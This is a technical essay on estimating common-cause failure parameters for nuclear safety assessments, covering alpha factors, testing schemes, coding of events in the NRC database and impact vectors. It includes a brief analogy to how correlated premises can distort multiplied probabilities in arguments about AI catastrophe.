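# Estimating common-cause failure parameters from sparse operating-event data, and what the practice offers AI risk estimates

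## Why joint failures need their own parameters

A common-cause failure (CCF) is the failure of two or more redundant components within a short time from one shared cause. Engineers install redundant components, such as a second cooling pump, so that the plant keeps a safety function when one component fails. A cause that disables both pumps removes that protection. Much of the work on quantifying such failures comes from nuclear power, where analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also called probabilistic safety assessment, to estimate how often a plant might suffer an accident such as damage to the reactor core. The analyst draws a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system's failure back to combinations of component failures. The analyst then assigns each component failure a probability and calculates the probability that the system fails.

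The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), reported that most of the recent assessments had found joint failures to be significant contributors to the frequency of core damage. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has similarly found that when plant operators lapse, a raised potential for common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial share of the lapse's risk. Yet joint failures are so rare that a single plant rarely has enough of them to support an estimate. Analysts therefore pool failure reports from many plants and use them to estimate a small set of parameters that describe only joint failures.

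### Two pumps

Suppose a plant has two identical standby pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails to start on one demand in a thousand. A demand is any test or emergency that calls on the pump. The probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has. If the failures are independent, the second probability is also 0.001, so the probability that both fail is 0.001 squared, or one in a million.

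The error is in that second number. In one of the IAEA's examples, a pump fails because moisture has got into its control cabinet. The maintenance crew had not sealed the cabinet properly, and something, perhaps a steam leak, later filled the pump room with humid air. If the crew made the same mistake on the other pump, and both pumps are in that room, the humid air can disable both. Given that the first pump has failed, the probability that the second also fails on demand is therefore higher than one in a thousand. Analysts use the term "coupling factor" for a shared feature that lets one cause reach several components. Here the coupling factors are the maintenance and the location, and in other cases the design may be one.

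Even a weak link between failures matters when the pumps are reliable. If each pump fails one time in a thousand, and 2% of the first pump's failures come from causes that also disable the second, the joint probability is about 21 in a million. Squaring the single-pump probability gives one in a million, which is too low by a factor of about twenty. If each pump fails one time in ten, with the same 2% link, squaring gives 0.01 and the right answer is about 0.012, an error few people would worry about.

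CCF parameters cover only the shared causes that the fault tree does not model explicitly. If both pumps draw power from one electrical bus, for example, the analyst can add the loss of the bus to the tree as its own event. The IAEA recommends modeling specific mechanisms this way wherever possible. It cites the assessment of the Surry plant in the United States, whose analysts added a term for steam binding that could affect all three trains of the auxiliary feedwater system. Including causes already in the tree in the CCF parameters as well would count some failures twice.

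For standby components, the "short time" in the definition is the minimum interval between effective opportunities to discover the fault. For components already in operation, it is the mission time, the period for which the assessment requires them to run.

### From component failures to alpha factors

A component group is the set of m similar redundant components in one plant that a shared cause could disable. NRC guidance points to features such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment for judging similarity. The standard models treat group members as interchangeable, so in a group of three pumps, A, B and C, A and B are as likely to fail together as B and C.

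Two kinds of probability then need separate symbols. The total failure probability, Q_T, is the probability that one given component fails, whether alone or in company. Qₖ is the probability of an event in which k specific components fail together and the rest of the group does not. With two pumps, Q_T = Q₁ + Q₂. With three, Q_T = Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃, because pump A can fail in a pair with B or in a pair with C. For a group of any size:

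Q_T = Σ C(m−1, k−1) × Qₖ, summed over k from 1 to m

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so C(m−1, k−1) is the number of ways a given component can fail with k−1 others.

The simplest way to describe the shared part is the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failure probability that is due to causes shared with the whole group. For a first pass through a fault tree, the IAEA suggests a value of 0.1, which is presumably conservative, meaning that it errs towards overstating risk. With Q_T at 0.001, this gives a one in ten thousand chance of losing both pumps. The beta factor model assumes that either a component fails by itself or the whole group fails. Those two outcomes are enough for two pumps. But if a plant has four pumps and needs two, the analyst also wants the probability of losing exactly three, and the model has no parameter for that.

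The Multiple Greek Letter model fills the gap by adding further fractions to beta, such as the share of joint failures that spread to at least a third component. The alpha factor model does it by sorting failure events by size. An alpha factor, αₖ, is the fraction of failure events in a component group that involve exactly k components:

αₖ = C(m, k) × Qₖ / Σ C(m, j) × Qⱼ, summed over j from 1 to m

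The factors for a group add up to one. Both models are more than thirty years old and still predominate in nuclear PRA, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The IAEA cites two benchmark exercises from the 1980s, one European and one Scandinavian, which both found that the choice between models is unimportant so long as analysts use a consistent set of data.

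### How the testing scheme enters

An alpha factor is a fraction of events, so analysts must convert it into the probability that particular components fail before using it in a fault tree. The conversion depends on how the plant tests its equipment. In non-staggered testing, staff test every component in the group at the same time. In staggered testing, they test one component at a time, at evenly spaced intervals. In the staggered routine described in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum* (Krcal and Bäckström, 2014), staff wait until the next component's turn if the tested component works, but if it fails, they immediately test all the others and repair whatever is broken.

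The guidelines that Mosleh and colleagues wrote for the NRC, usually cited by their report number, NUREG/CR-5485, give a formula for each scheme.

Non-staggered: Qₖ = k / C(m−1, k−1) × (αₖ / α_t) × Q_T, where α_t = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ

Staggered: Qₖ = 1 / C(m−1, k−1) × αₖ × Q_T

For the two pumps, assume Q_T = 0.001 and α₂ = 0.016. This α₂ is realistic in size, since Ma and colleagues give 0.0107 for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. Then α₁ is 0.984 and α_t is 0.984 + 0.032 = 1.016. The staggered formula gives Q₂ = 0.016 × 0.001, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The non-staggered formula gives 2 × (0.016 / 1.016) × 0.001, or about 3.15 × 10⁻⁵. The pumps can also fail separately on the same occasion, with probability Q₁², which adds a little to each total.

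| Expected losses of both pumps, per million demands | From one shared cause | By coincidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence assumed | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CCF, staggered testing | 16.0 | 0.97 | 17.0 |
| CCF, non-staggered testing | 31.5 | 0.94 | 32.4 |

The same α₂ gives two answers about a factor of two apart because testing the pumps alternately, instead of together, roughly doubles the number of chances to find a joint failure. Suppose a record contains 1,000 failure events, of which 984 disabled one pump and 16 disabled both, for a total of 1,016 individual pump failures. If staff test the pumps together, a Q_T of 0.001 implies 1,016,000 individual pump starts, or 508,000 test sessions. The joint failure probability is then 16/508,000, or 3.15 × 10⁻⁵. If staff alternate between the pumps, every test is a check for joint failure, since a pump that starts proves that the two have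 not failed together. Each of the 1,000 events now appears as one failed test, so a Q_T of 0.001 implies 1,000,000 tests, and the joint failure probability is 16/1,000,000, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

Krcal and Bäckström derive the staggered formula in general terms from the same fact, that for given event counts the estimate of Qₖ is k times as large under non-staggered testing as under staggered testing. They also point out that the formula holds Q_T fixed, although staggering should lower Q_T too if each successful test rules out every joint failure that includes the tested component. The correction would be only 1.6% for the two pumps. In their own examples, which use sets of four alpha factors, it ranges from 3.3% to 21.7% and is largest where joint failures are most common. They leave open which treatment is right, and the choice makes little difference at ordinary alpha values.

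A mismatch between the formula and the plant's actual testing practice causes more error. According to Krcal and Bäckström, staggered testing is the most common scheme, yet assessments often assume that it is not used and may then overstate the risk. An assessment can also assume more staggering than the plant uses. Suppose a plant has four pumps in two trains, and staff test both pumps in one train together and those in the other train later. The staggered formula for a group of four assumes more separate checks than the staff carry out, so the result may be too low.

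Assuming independence also greatly understates the chance of joint failure in larger groups. One set of values from Krcal and Bäckström is α₂ = 0.0242, α₃ = 0.0107 and α₄ = 0.00389. With Q_T at 0.001 again, independence gives a one in a trillion chance of losing all four pumps. The staggered formula gives 3.9 in a million, nearly four million times higher, and the non-staggered formula gives about 15 in a million. The divisor C(m−1, k−1) accounts for the number of possible groups of size k that include a given pump. Each of the four pumps belongs to three possible pairs, so the formula divides α₂ by three, and the chance that one particular pair fails together under staggered testing is about 8 in a million.

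### Why analysts count events

An analyst could try to estimate Q₂ directly, by dividing the number of joint failures by the number of times the plant called on both pumps. Failure reports do not supply the second number. Analysts often have to work it out from operating practice, and for larger groups they need it for every possible pair and triple. The alpha factor needs only counts of failures:

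αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

where nₖ is the number of events in which exactly k components failed. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, call it an empirical ratio between independent and common-cause failures. The ratio suits the data that plants have. In what the IAEA calls the most common situation, a plant's own records are good enough to estimate how often a single component fails but not how often several fail together. The analyst can then take Q_T from the plant and the alpha factors from a wider collection. The number of demands has not gone away altogether, since assumptions about it are built into the model, and this is why the testing scheme changes the answer.

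Taking the two numbers from different sources can give a wrong estimate, because α₂ depends on single failures as much as on joint ones. Suppose better maintenance halves the single failures in the record of 984 single and 16 joint failures, and leaves the joint ones unchanged. α₂ nearly doubles, to 16 out of 508, or 0.031, although the pumps fail together as often as before. Q_T falls by about half, so the product of the two is still 16 in a million. But an analyst who combines the plant's new Q_T with the old α₂ from the wider collection gets 8 in a million, half the true value. The benchmark exercises' condition about consistent data is therefore demanding.

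The numerator is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare. With α₂ at 0.016, a plant that has recorded 50 pump failures still has about a 45% chance of having seen no joint failure, and the estimate of α₂ from its own data would then be zero. Recording 50 failures would take about 50,000 starts at a Q_T of 0.001, or about two thousand years for two pumps tested monthly.

Pooling data from the whole American nuclear industry helps less than it used to. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events in the NRC's database for 1997–2001, or 32.8 a year, and 13 for 2017–2020, or 3.3 a year. Complete events, in which every component in the group certainly failed at the same time and from the same cause, fell from 25 in the first period to 2 in the second. Ma and colleagues expect the parameters to become harder to estimate and suggest that analysts may need a new method.

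Good practice at the plant also obscures some of the evidence. A crew that finds a fault in one pump may inspect the other, see the same fault beginning, and repair it before it fails. The record then contains one failure and one near miss. The IAEA advises analysts to treat such cases as potential common-cause failures, which leaves open how much weight to give each one.

The denominator also depends on how analysts code the reports. Single failures are far more common than joint ones, but analysts must still decide what counts as a failure. Under the IAEA's rules, a minor leak that sends a pump to maintenance does not count, and neither, as a best estimate, does a fault that disappears when staff immediately repeat the test. If a pump stops because its power supply is dead, the failure is assigned to the power supply. Reports do not always contain enough detail to apply such rules, and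 a collection that misses half of the single failures inflates α₂ just as much as the maintenance programme did.

Some arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe rest on the same kind of multiplication. The author divides the argument into premises that must all be true for the conclusion to hold, gives each one a probability, and multiplies the probabilities. If a single fact would make several premises true together, and the author has judged each premise on its own, the product can be too low for the same reason that 0.001 squared is too low. Nuclear analysts can correct for this with a fraction estimated from past failures, however few, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate one.

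## The NRC database of common-cause events

The event counts used to estimate American alpha factors come from a database that Idaho National Laboratory (INL) maintains for the NRC, with events going back to 1980. Plants report failures, and INL's analysts decide which of them to group as common-cause events. Their rules are in the 2007 edition of the NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*.

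### From plant reports to a common-cause event

INL receives reports from two sources. The first is Licensee Event Reports, which a plant's operator files with the NRC after an event that meets the agency's reporting criteria. One report often describes several failures. The second is an equipment database in which each record normally covers the failure of one component, so a joint failure may appear as two separate records, perhaps weeks apart, that an analyst has to connect. This database was the Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System (NPRDS) until 1996, and the Equipment Performance and Information Exchange (EPIX) replaced it in 1997. EPIX has since become the Industry Reporting and Information System of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body (Ma and Kvarfordt 2022, *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*).

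Before searching, the analysts define each component's boundaries and what counts as a failure. An auxiliary feedwater pump, for example, includes its motor and circuit breaker. The analysts don't count a dead indicator light on a valve as a failure, but they do count a circuit breaker in the wrong position if it would have stopped a pump from starting, even if staff noticed it before the pump was needed.

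The analysts then read the reports, discard those that describe no failure or concern other equipment, remove duplicates, and sort the rest by plant, system, component, type of failure and date. For standby equipment, they consider failures together if they fall within one test interval plus 25%, because plants may extend the interval by that much. For emergency diesel generators, which plants test monthly, the NRC recommends a window of 39 days. Repeated failures of one component do not make a common-cause event, and each component counts only once within an event. Without that rule, two valves that each failed three times could look like the loss of a whole group of six.

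A set of failures enters the database as a common-cause event if it meets four criteria:

1. Two or more components failed, were degraded, or had a defect that would have made them fail if the plant had called on them.
2. The failures came close enough together to put in doubt the function that the risk assessment relies on.
3. They had a single shared cause and a coupling factor.
4. The cause was not a failure of equipment outside the component boundary, such as the power supply or the cooling water.

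The first criterion is broader than the usual definition of a common-cause failure, so the database includes events in which nothing failed outright. In April 2000, tests at the Limerick 1 reactor showed that 12 of its 14 safety relief valves opened at too high a pressure because corrosion had bonded two of their internal parts. The excess ranged from 3.6% to 9.7%, against a tolerance of 1%. The analysts judged each of the 12 valves to be only slightly degraded, but together they still count as one common-cause event.

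The fourth criterion excludes some severe events from the parameter estimates. At San Onofre 1 in June 1985, an electrical overload cut the power to two of six safety injection valves, and both failed completely at the same moment. A fault tree would normally already include the loss of that power supply, so the analysts recorded the event but labeled it "explicitly modeled".

The database can also count one incident as more than one event. INL collects the data reactor by reactor, so if the diesel generators at a two-reactor site share a bad design, the analysts enter one event for each reactor. They also write a separate record for each type of failure, for example when one pump fails to start and another starts but then stops. According to Ma and colleagues, INL now plans a limited study of failures that affect neighboring reactors, because some risk models apply the single-reactor parameters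 to such cases and may overstate the risk.

### Coding one event

In January 1987, two of the three auxiliary feedwater pumps at Millstone 3 shut down automatically during testing. The inlet pressure had dropped briefly as the pumps started, which set off a trip meant to protect them from low pressure. The pump vendor considered the trip unnecessary, and the plant removed it.

The analysts coded the cause as a design error. The cause field usually holds the proximate cause, the condition that most obviously led to the failure, because plant reports often do not identify the root cause. For the pump with moisture in its control cabinet, the proximate cause would be the humidity. The open seal would be a "conditioning event", which made the pump vulnerable, and the steam leak a "trigger event", which brought about the failure. An analyst who knows only about the humidity can still code the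 failure, but the record will not help anyone prevent similar failures.

The NRC sorts coupling factors into five classes: hardware quality, design, maintenance, operation and environment. The analysts chose the internal parts subclass of design because both pumps had the same trip.

The shock type was harder to decide. A lethal shock is certain to fail every component in a group, whatever the group's size. The analysts coded this shock as non-lethal because the shutdowns were random and inconsistent, although both pumps had the trip feature, which might suggest a lethal shock.

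The analysts also had to decide how many components the cause could have affected. The plant had three auxiliary feedwater pumps, but a steam turbine drove the third, and the plant's report mentioned only the two with electric motors. They set the group size at two. With a group size of three, the same incident would be evidence about losing two of three pumps, with one still working.

Three further fields hold numerical ratings of how badly each component was affected, how close together in time the failures occurred, and how sure the analyst is that they had the same cause.

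| Value | Component degradation | Timing, for standby equipment | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Failed completely | The second component had no successful test or demand between the two failures | The cause is the same, often with the same parts affected |
| 0.5 | Could do part of its job | It had one success in between | The reports do not state a common cause, but there is evidence of one |
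| 0.1 | Slightly degraded | It had two successes in between | The reports give different causes, and a common root is speculative |
| 0.01 | Officially inoperable, but hardly affected | Not used | Not used |
| 0 | Did not fail | Not used | Not used |

If the second component succeeded more than twice between the two failures, the analysts do not treat them as a common-cause event. When a fault is immediately apparent, as when a running pump sets off an alarm, they instead compare the time between the failures with the mission time, usually 24 hours.

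Both Millstone pumps tripped in the same round of testing and for the same reason, so the analysts gave timing and shared cause 1.0 each. They gave each pump 0.5 for degradation because they judged that the pumps would still have worked intermittently. A stricter analyst could have given each pump 1.0 because both shut down when tested. With every value at 1.0, Millstone would have been a complete event. Complete events have become so rare that decisions like this one noticeably change their number.

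Another event from San Onofre 1 is at the weak end of the scale. In 1990, two of the plant's three auxiliary feedwater pumps leaked excessively from worn packing, one in April and the other in July. The analysts assigned values of 0.1 for timing, 0.5 for shared cause and 0.1 for the degradation of each leaking pump. The database also records this as one common-cause event, and the coded values later determine how much it counts in an estimate.

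### Judgment and review

The shared-cause field depends heavily on how plant staff wrote their reports. In one of the NRC's examples, two check valves were binding. Staff attributed the binding in one valve to wear on a hinge pin and in the other to misalignment, which investigators traced to poor repair instructions. These may be separate causes, but the same instructions might have left the first valve misaligned and so caused the wear, or two mechanics might have described the same fault differently. The recommended value for the field in this case is 0.5.

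A second INL analyst reviews every coded event and must resolve any differences with the first analyst before the event is accepted. A reviewer from outside the laboratory then checks the result. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors and Causal Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes a further check by a risk analyst, who compares the events with experience from risk assessments. The final, independent reviewers usually come from industry groups such as the association of pressurized water reactor owners. They know the equipment well, but the groups' members benefit from low estimates.

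Reviewers can catch a misapplied rule, but they cannot recover what the plant left out of its report. Ma, Atwood and Schroeder accept that identifying events still depends on engineering judgment. Even the published examples contain an error. At South Texas 1, one pump failed because its shaft sleeve cracked, and staff found similar cracking in another. The NRC's explanation describes the shock as lethal, but the accompanying form lists it as non-lethal. The form must be right, because the rules allow a shock to be classed as lethal only if every component failed completely, and the second pump has a degradation value of 0.1.

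Outsiders have little chance of finding such slips in the rest of the data because, according to Ma and Kvarfordt, only NRC and INL staff and members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations have access to the database.

### Counting single failures

Estimating an alpha factor also requires the number of failures that involved only one component. The analysts first count every failure as if it were independent and look for connections afterwards. For each failure, they record the system, component, type of failure, number of failures and degradation value. If a plant reported a failure in both a Licensee Event Report and the equipment database, they keep the report and mark the database entry as a duplicate. They leave out faults that staff find while checking a repair, because the component has not yet returned to service. The totals are not always whole numbers, presumably because a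 slight failure counts for less than a full one. For motor-driven pumps in normally running systems, for instance, Ma and Kvarfordt give 84.1 independent failures to start.

The analysts must also count only plants where a joint failure is possible. Ma and Kvarfordt corrected a mistake of this kind in the 2020 parameters for turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps. Most pressurized water reactors have only one such pump, which cannot fail jointly with another, but the original calculation included failures at those reactors. Only five reactors have two or more. Excluding the others reduced the number of single failures to start from 60.1 to zero, and α₂ more than tripled, from 0.0057 to 0.0205. There were no common-cause events before or after the correction, so the increase came entirely from the smaller denominator. The estimate is above zero because it starts from an industry-wide prior.

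### The international exchange

Other countries pool their events through the International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The Nordic countries use ICDE data for a handbook of CCF parameters. Its second edition came out in 2021 with about twice as much data as the first. *Update of the Common Cause Failure Reliability Data Book* (Håkansson and Johanson, 2022) describes how the handbook is compiled.

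The compilers start from a verbal description of each component's condition (complete failure, degraded, incipient or working), whereas INL's analysts assign a number when they code the event. The Nordic method also requires the observation time, which is the number of years of operation the data cover for each component group, including years without events. The compilers can then estimate directly how often two, three or four components fail together, without using the ratio of joint to single failures, so an incomplete count of single failures affects the estimates less. However, the estimates can be wrong if the observation time does not match the events, for example if a country reports all its component groups but misses some of their failures.

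Most of the handbook's data come from Sweden, Finland and Germany. Other members' data are added for components such as batteries, for which those three countries have too little. For pairs of emergency diesel generators, the mean rate at which both fail to start is about a tenth of the rate for a single generator, but this joint rate is very uncertain, with a 95th percentile more than 700,000 times the 5th. In groups of four generators, the mean rate for losing all four is slightly higher than the rate for losing any three, so a model in which failures always become much rarer as more generators are involved would not fit.

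### Why the number of events is falling

The American counts have fallen in every period since 1997. Ma and colleagues give these totals, from which the last column follows:

| Period | All events | Per year | Complete events | Per year | Complete, as share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 | 5.0 | 15% |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 | 4.6 | 22% |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 | 2.8 | 18% |
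| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 | 1.0 | 11% |
| 2017–2020 (four years) | 13 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.5 | 15% |

The decline began well before 1997. INL's updates moved the start of the data from 1980 to 1985, then 1991, then 1997, each time to leave out the high counts of earlier years.

This table disagrees with a 2010 white paper that Ma, Atwood and Schroeder summarize. The white paper has 32 complete events for 1995–2005, while the table has 48 for 1997–2006. The counts could both be right only if at least 16 complete events occurred in 2006.

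The selection rules have changed at least once. According to Ma and Kvarfordt, since the 2015 update INL has excluded from its parameter estimates events labeled "explicitly modeled" and cases where equipment was out of service but had not failed. That change cannot explain the gap, because it would lower the newer count, which is the higher of the two. It is also unlikely to explain the decline, because applying the same rule to the whole period would remove events from the early years too.

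Ma and colleagues do not identify the cause of the decline. Plant closures explain only a small part of the tenfold drop. The switch from NPRDS to EPIX in 1997 cannot explain why the counts kept falling for two decades afterwards. The written criteria have not changed much either, since the version Ma and Kvarfordt give in 2022 is close to the 2007 version.

Even under the same rules, plants may now describe minor faults in less detail, or analysts may have become stricter about borderline cases. If that were the main reason for the decline, borderline events should have disappeared first, and complete events should make up a growing share of the total. Their share was 15% at both the start and the end. The last figure rests on only two events, but the earlier periods show no rise either. This is some evidence that joint failures really have become rarer, although it does not rule out a loss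 of reports that affected severe and minor events equally.

The ratio of joint to single failures should help here, because α₂ would stay about the same if plants were reporting less of everything. But INL's published averages are not cleanly comparable. For groups of two, Ma, Atwood and Schroeder list an average α₂ of 0.0406 from the 1991–2005 data and 0.0257 from the 1991–2007 data. Two more years of events could hardly account for that drop, so the method or the selection of events probably changed as well.

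The Nordic handbook has more direct evidence, though for other countries. Håkansson and Johanson divide events from 1990 to 2019 into those due to design and those due to earlier human error, such as a maintenance mistake that leaves equipment unable to work. The number of design events fell significantly, while the number of human-error events stayed almost constant. A general decline in reporting would probably have reduced both, so the pattern better fits plants finding and correcting design faults. If the same thing happened in the United States, alpha factors that rely on older events give too much weight to design faults that plants have since fixed, and too little to human error.

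## Impact vectors for ambiguous events

Analysts have only about three American events a year left to work from, so an estimate depends heavily on how much each event counts. The formula for αₖ uses nₖ, the number of events in which exactly k components failed. But if a report describes two worn pumps that might still have worked, no whole number is right. Analysts therefore turn each report into an impact vector, which lists the expected number of events with 1, 2, up to m failures. Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues set out the method in *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), and the NRC adopted it in its later studies.

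### Averaging over hypotheses

Suppose a shared cause disabled two of three pumps, and staff found the same fault beginning in the third. The analyst judges that the third pump would have failed with probability 0.1 if the plant had needed it. Either the event disabled two pumps, represented by the vector (0, 1, 0), or it disabled all three, represented by (0, 0, 1). The analyst multiplies the first vector by 0.9 and the second by 0.1, then adds the results to get (0, 0.9, 0.1).

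Analysts treat doubt about the cause the same way. If two of the pumps failed close together, and a shared cause is as likely as two separate causes, the hypotheses are one double failure, (0, 1, 0), and two single failures, (2, 0, 0). The average is (1, 0.5, 0). An entry can be greater than one because a single report may describe several separate failures.

Analysts choose the weights by judgment, so two analysts who agree on the facts can still write different vectors. The NRC's 2007 manual for its database limits this freedom. Analysts rate each event on fixed scales, and a formula turns the ratings into a vector.

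### The NRC's formula

The degradation value pᵢ serves as the probability that component i would have failed. The permitted values are 1.0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.

The timing factor and the shared-cause factor can each be 1.0, 0.5 or 0.1. Their product, s, is used as the probability that the failures were one common-cause event. This product can only be 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01.

Let Pₖ be the probability that exactly k components fail if each one fails independently with its own probability pᵢ. The entries of the vector are then:

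F₁ = s × P₁ + (1 − s) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ)

Fₖ = s × Pₖ, for k from 2 to m

The second part of F₁ covers the possibility that the failures were unrelated, in which case each counts as a separate single failure. For the three pumps above, the degradation values are 1, 1 and 0.1, and s is 1. P₂ is then 0.9 and P₃ is 0.1, so the formula gives the same vector as the hypotheses did.

Ma, Atwood and Schroeder list the vectors of twelve events from the database. Ten contain only ones and zeros. The other two, both from 1998 and in groups of two components, contain fractions. One of these is (1.8, 0.1), which fits two complete failures with s = 0.1. Both components certainly failed, so P₂ is 1 and P₁ is 0. F₂ is therefore 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and F₁ is 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 1.8.

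The other vector is (1.45, 0.025), which fits degradation values of 1 and 0.5 with s at 0.05. P₁ and P₂ are both 0.5 because the second component had an even chance of failing. F₂ is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and F₁ is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.45.

These are also the only ratings on the scales that fit. F₁ + 2F₂ equals p₁ + p₂ for any value of s, because doubt about the cause changes how the failures are grouped but not the expected number of failed components. For the first vector the sum is 2, so both components must have a value of 1. For the second it is 1.5, and the only two permitted values that add up to 1.5 are 1 and 0.5. The value of s then follows from F₂. An outsider without the coded record can therefore work out the component values and s from the vector, but not whether the analysts doubted the timing or the shared cause more.

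The formula also shows how much the pump events at Millstone 3 and San Onofre 1 count.

| Event | Degradation values | s | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone 3, 1987, as coded | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Millstone 3, if each pump had been given 1.0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| San Onofre 1, 1990 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.199 | 0.0005 |

An event like the one at San Onofre counts as 1/2,000 of a joint failure, so analysts can enter such weak cases in the database with little harm. The Millstone decision matters far more, because a stricter reading of the same shutdowns would have given them four times the weight.

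### Adding the vectors up

To get nₖ, the analyst adds the vectors entry by entry. Events from groups of different sizes can't go into the same sum until the analyst has converted them to a common size, so the twelve examples give five separate totals:

| Group size | Events | Sum of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | (3.25, 0.125) |
| 4 | 4 | (0, 3, 0, 1) |
| 5 | 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 6 | 3 | (0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0) |
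| 8 | 2 | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

The analyst then adds to n₁ the single failures that nobody linked to another failure. Suppose a record for pairs contains 100 of these, along with the two events from 1998. Then n₁ is 103.25, n₂ is 0.125, and α₂ is 0.125 / 103.375, or about 0.0012. If the analyst had counted both reports as certain joint failures, α₂ would be 2/102, or about 0.020, about sixteen times as high.

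In a larger collection, the doubtful events have less influence. For 1997–2015, Ma, Atwood and Schroeder count 61 common-cause events in groups of two, of which 34 were complete and 27 partial. An event is partial if at least one of its ratings is below 1.0, which includes many events that nobody doubts, such as the certain failure of two pumps out of four. In a group of two, however, an event qualifies only if both components are affected, so a partial event always involves some doubt and its F₂ is at most 0.5. The 27 partial events therefore add between almost nothing and 13.5 to the 34 complete ones. Even if the analysts had rated all 27 as complete, the count would be 61, less than twice the lowest possible total of about 34.

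Estimates for one type of component rest on far fewer events than that. With one complete event and three doubtful ones, n₂ could range from about 1 to 2.5, depending on which of the ratings allowed for partial events the analysts chose. If they had rated all four events as complete, n₂ would be 4.

### Independence inside the formula

The formula for Pₖ multiplies the degradation values, which treats the damaged components as if they fail independently. Common-cause parameters exist because multiplying the failure probabilities of whole components gives the wrong answer when their failures share a cause, and the calculation of Pₖ can be wrong for the same reason.

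Corrosion had left the 12 safety relief valves at Limerick 1 slightly degraded. If s was 1 and each valve had a degradation value of 0.1, the formula gives a 28% chance that none would have failed, 38% for exactly one, 23% for exactly two, and 2.6% for four or more. The chance of losing all 12 is one in a trillion. But the valves had the same corrosion and would have faced the same surge in pressure. If the outcome depends on the severity of the surge, a surge that causes one valve to fail may well cause the rest to fail too. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all 12 fail and a 90% chance that none do. The expected number of failed valves is 1.2 either way, so the degradation values alone cannot show which distribution is right.

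For Millstone, the same extreme would double F₂ from 0.25 to 0.5. The analysts described those shutdowns as random and inconsistent, which is some reason to treat the pumps separately, but there is less reason to treat corroded valves that way. In the hypothesis method, the analyst can account for linked outcomes by giving a high weight to "all of them fail", but the formula has no input for how strongly the outcomes are linked. Complete events are unaffected because every degradation value is already 1.0. The error therefore affects events with several partly degraded components, and it makes large joint failures look rarer than they are.

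### What averaging leaves out

Once the analyst has averaged the hypotheses, the estimate no longer shows the uncertainty about which one is true. Suppose a record has 50 clear single failures and one event with the vector (1.8, 0.1). The averaged counts give an α₂ of 0.1/51.9, or 0.0019. With probability 0.9, the two failures were separate, so the record contains 52 single failures and no joint one, and the estimate would be zero. With probability 0.1, they were one event, and the estimate would be 1/51, or 0.0196. The averaged estimate is close to the probability-weighted mean of these two values, but it doesn't show that the estimate from the actual history would be either zero or about ten times higher.

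Ten events with that vector add up to (18, 1), the same as 18 certain single failures and one certain joint failure. The first record is weaker evidence because its number of joint failures is uncertain. If the uncertainties about the ten events are independent, there is a 35% chance that no joint failure happened, a 39% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. An analyst who keeps only the sums will treat the two records as equally good evidence.

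The effect on the width of the uncertainty range can be estimated roughly. For a count of about one, chance alone produces a variance of about one. Doubt over the ten events adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the variance nearly doubles and the range should be almost 40% wider. A prior distribution would add some spread of its own and make the relative difference smaller. For the 61 events in groups of two, the same calculation gives a range at most about 7% wider, because the certain events dominate. Averaging is therefore a reasonable shortcut for pooled data but a poor one for a component type with a handful of doubtful reports, where analysts most need a range that reflects the full uncertainty.

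The alternative is to calculate the result for each possible history and then combine the results, weighted by how probable each history is. Siu and Mosleh (1989) developed a Bayesian method for uncertain event data and applied it to an auxiliary feedwater system with three pumps. Their data are also uncertain because an event recorded elsewhere may not be relevant to the plant under study.

The obvious drawback is the number of histories, which doubles with each event that has two readings. Ten such events have 1,024 combinations. The 1997–2015 collection has 212 partial events, and if only a quarter of them had two readings, there would be about nine quadrillion combinations. Vaidogas, writing about Bayesian updating with imprecise data, says averaging out the data uncertainties is one of the few approaches that seem practical.

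Probability generating functions shorten much of this arithmetic. The function for an event with a 10% chance of being a joint failure is 0.9 + 0.1x. When the functions for all the events are multiplied together, the coefficient of x² is the probability of exactly two joint failures. A computer can do this for hundreds of events without listing the combinations. *Extensions of the uncertainty quantification of common cause failure rates* (Vaurio, 2002) uses these functions to combine doubt about the events with ordinary statistical uncertainty.

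Vaurio also needed a more detailed record of each event. An entry of 1.8 could mean a 90% chance of two single failures and a 10% chance of none, or an 80% chance of two and a 20% chance of one. Both have the same average but different spreads. His generalized impact vectors keep separate weights for one event and for two events of the same size within a single report. Much of the remaining work is therefore bookkeeping, because the analyst has to store the hypotheses as well as their average. This is easy with the NRC's ratings, since anyone who has all the ratings can rebuild the hypotheses from them.

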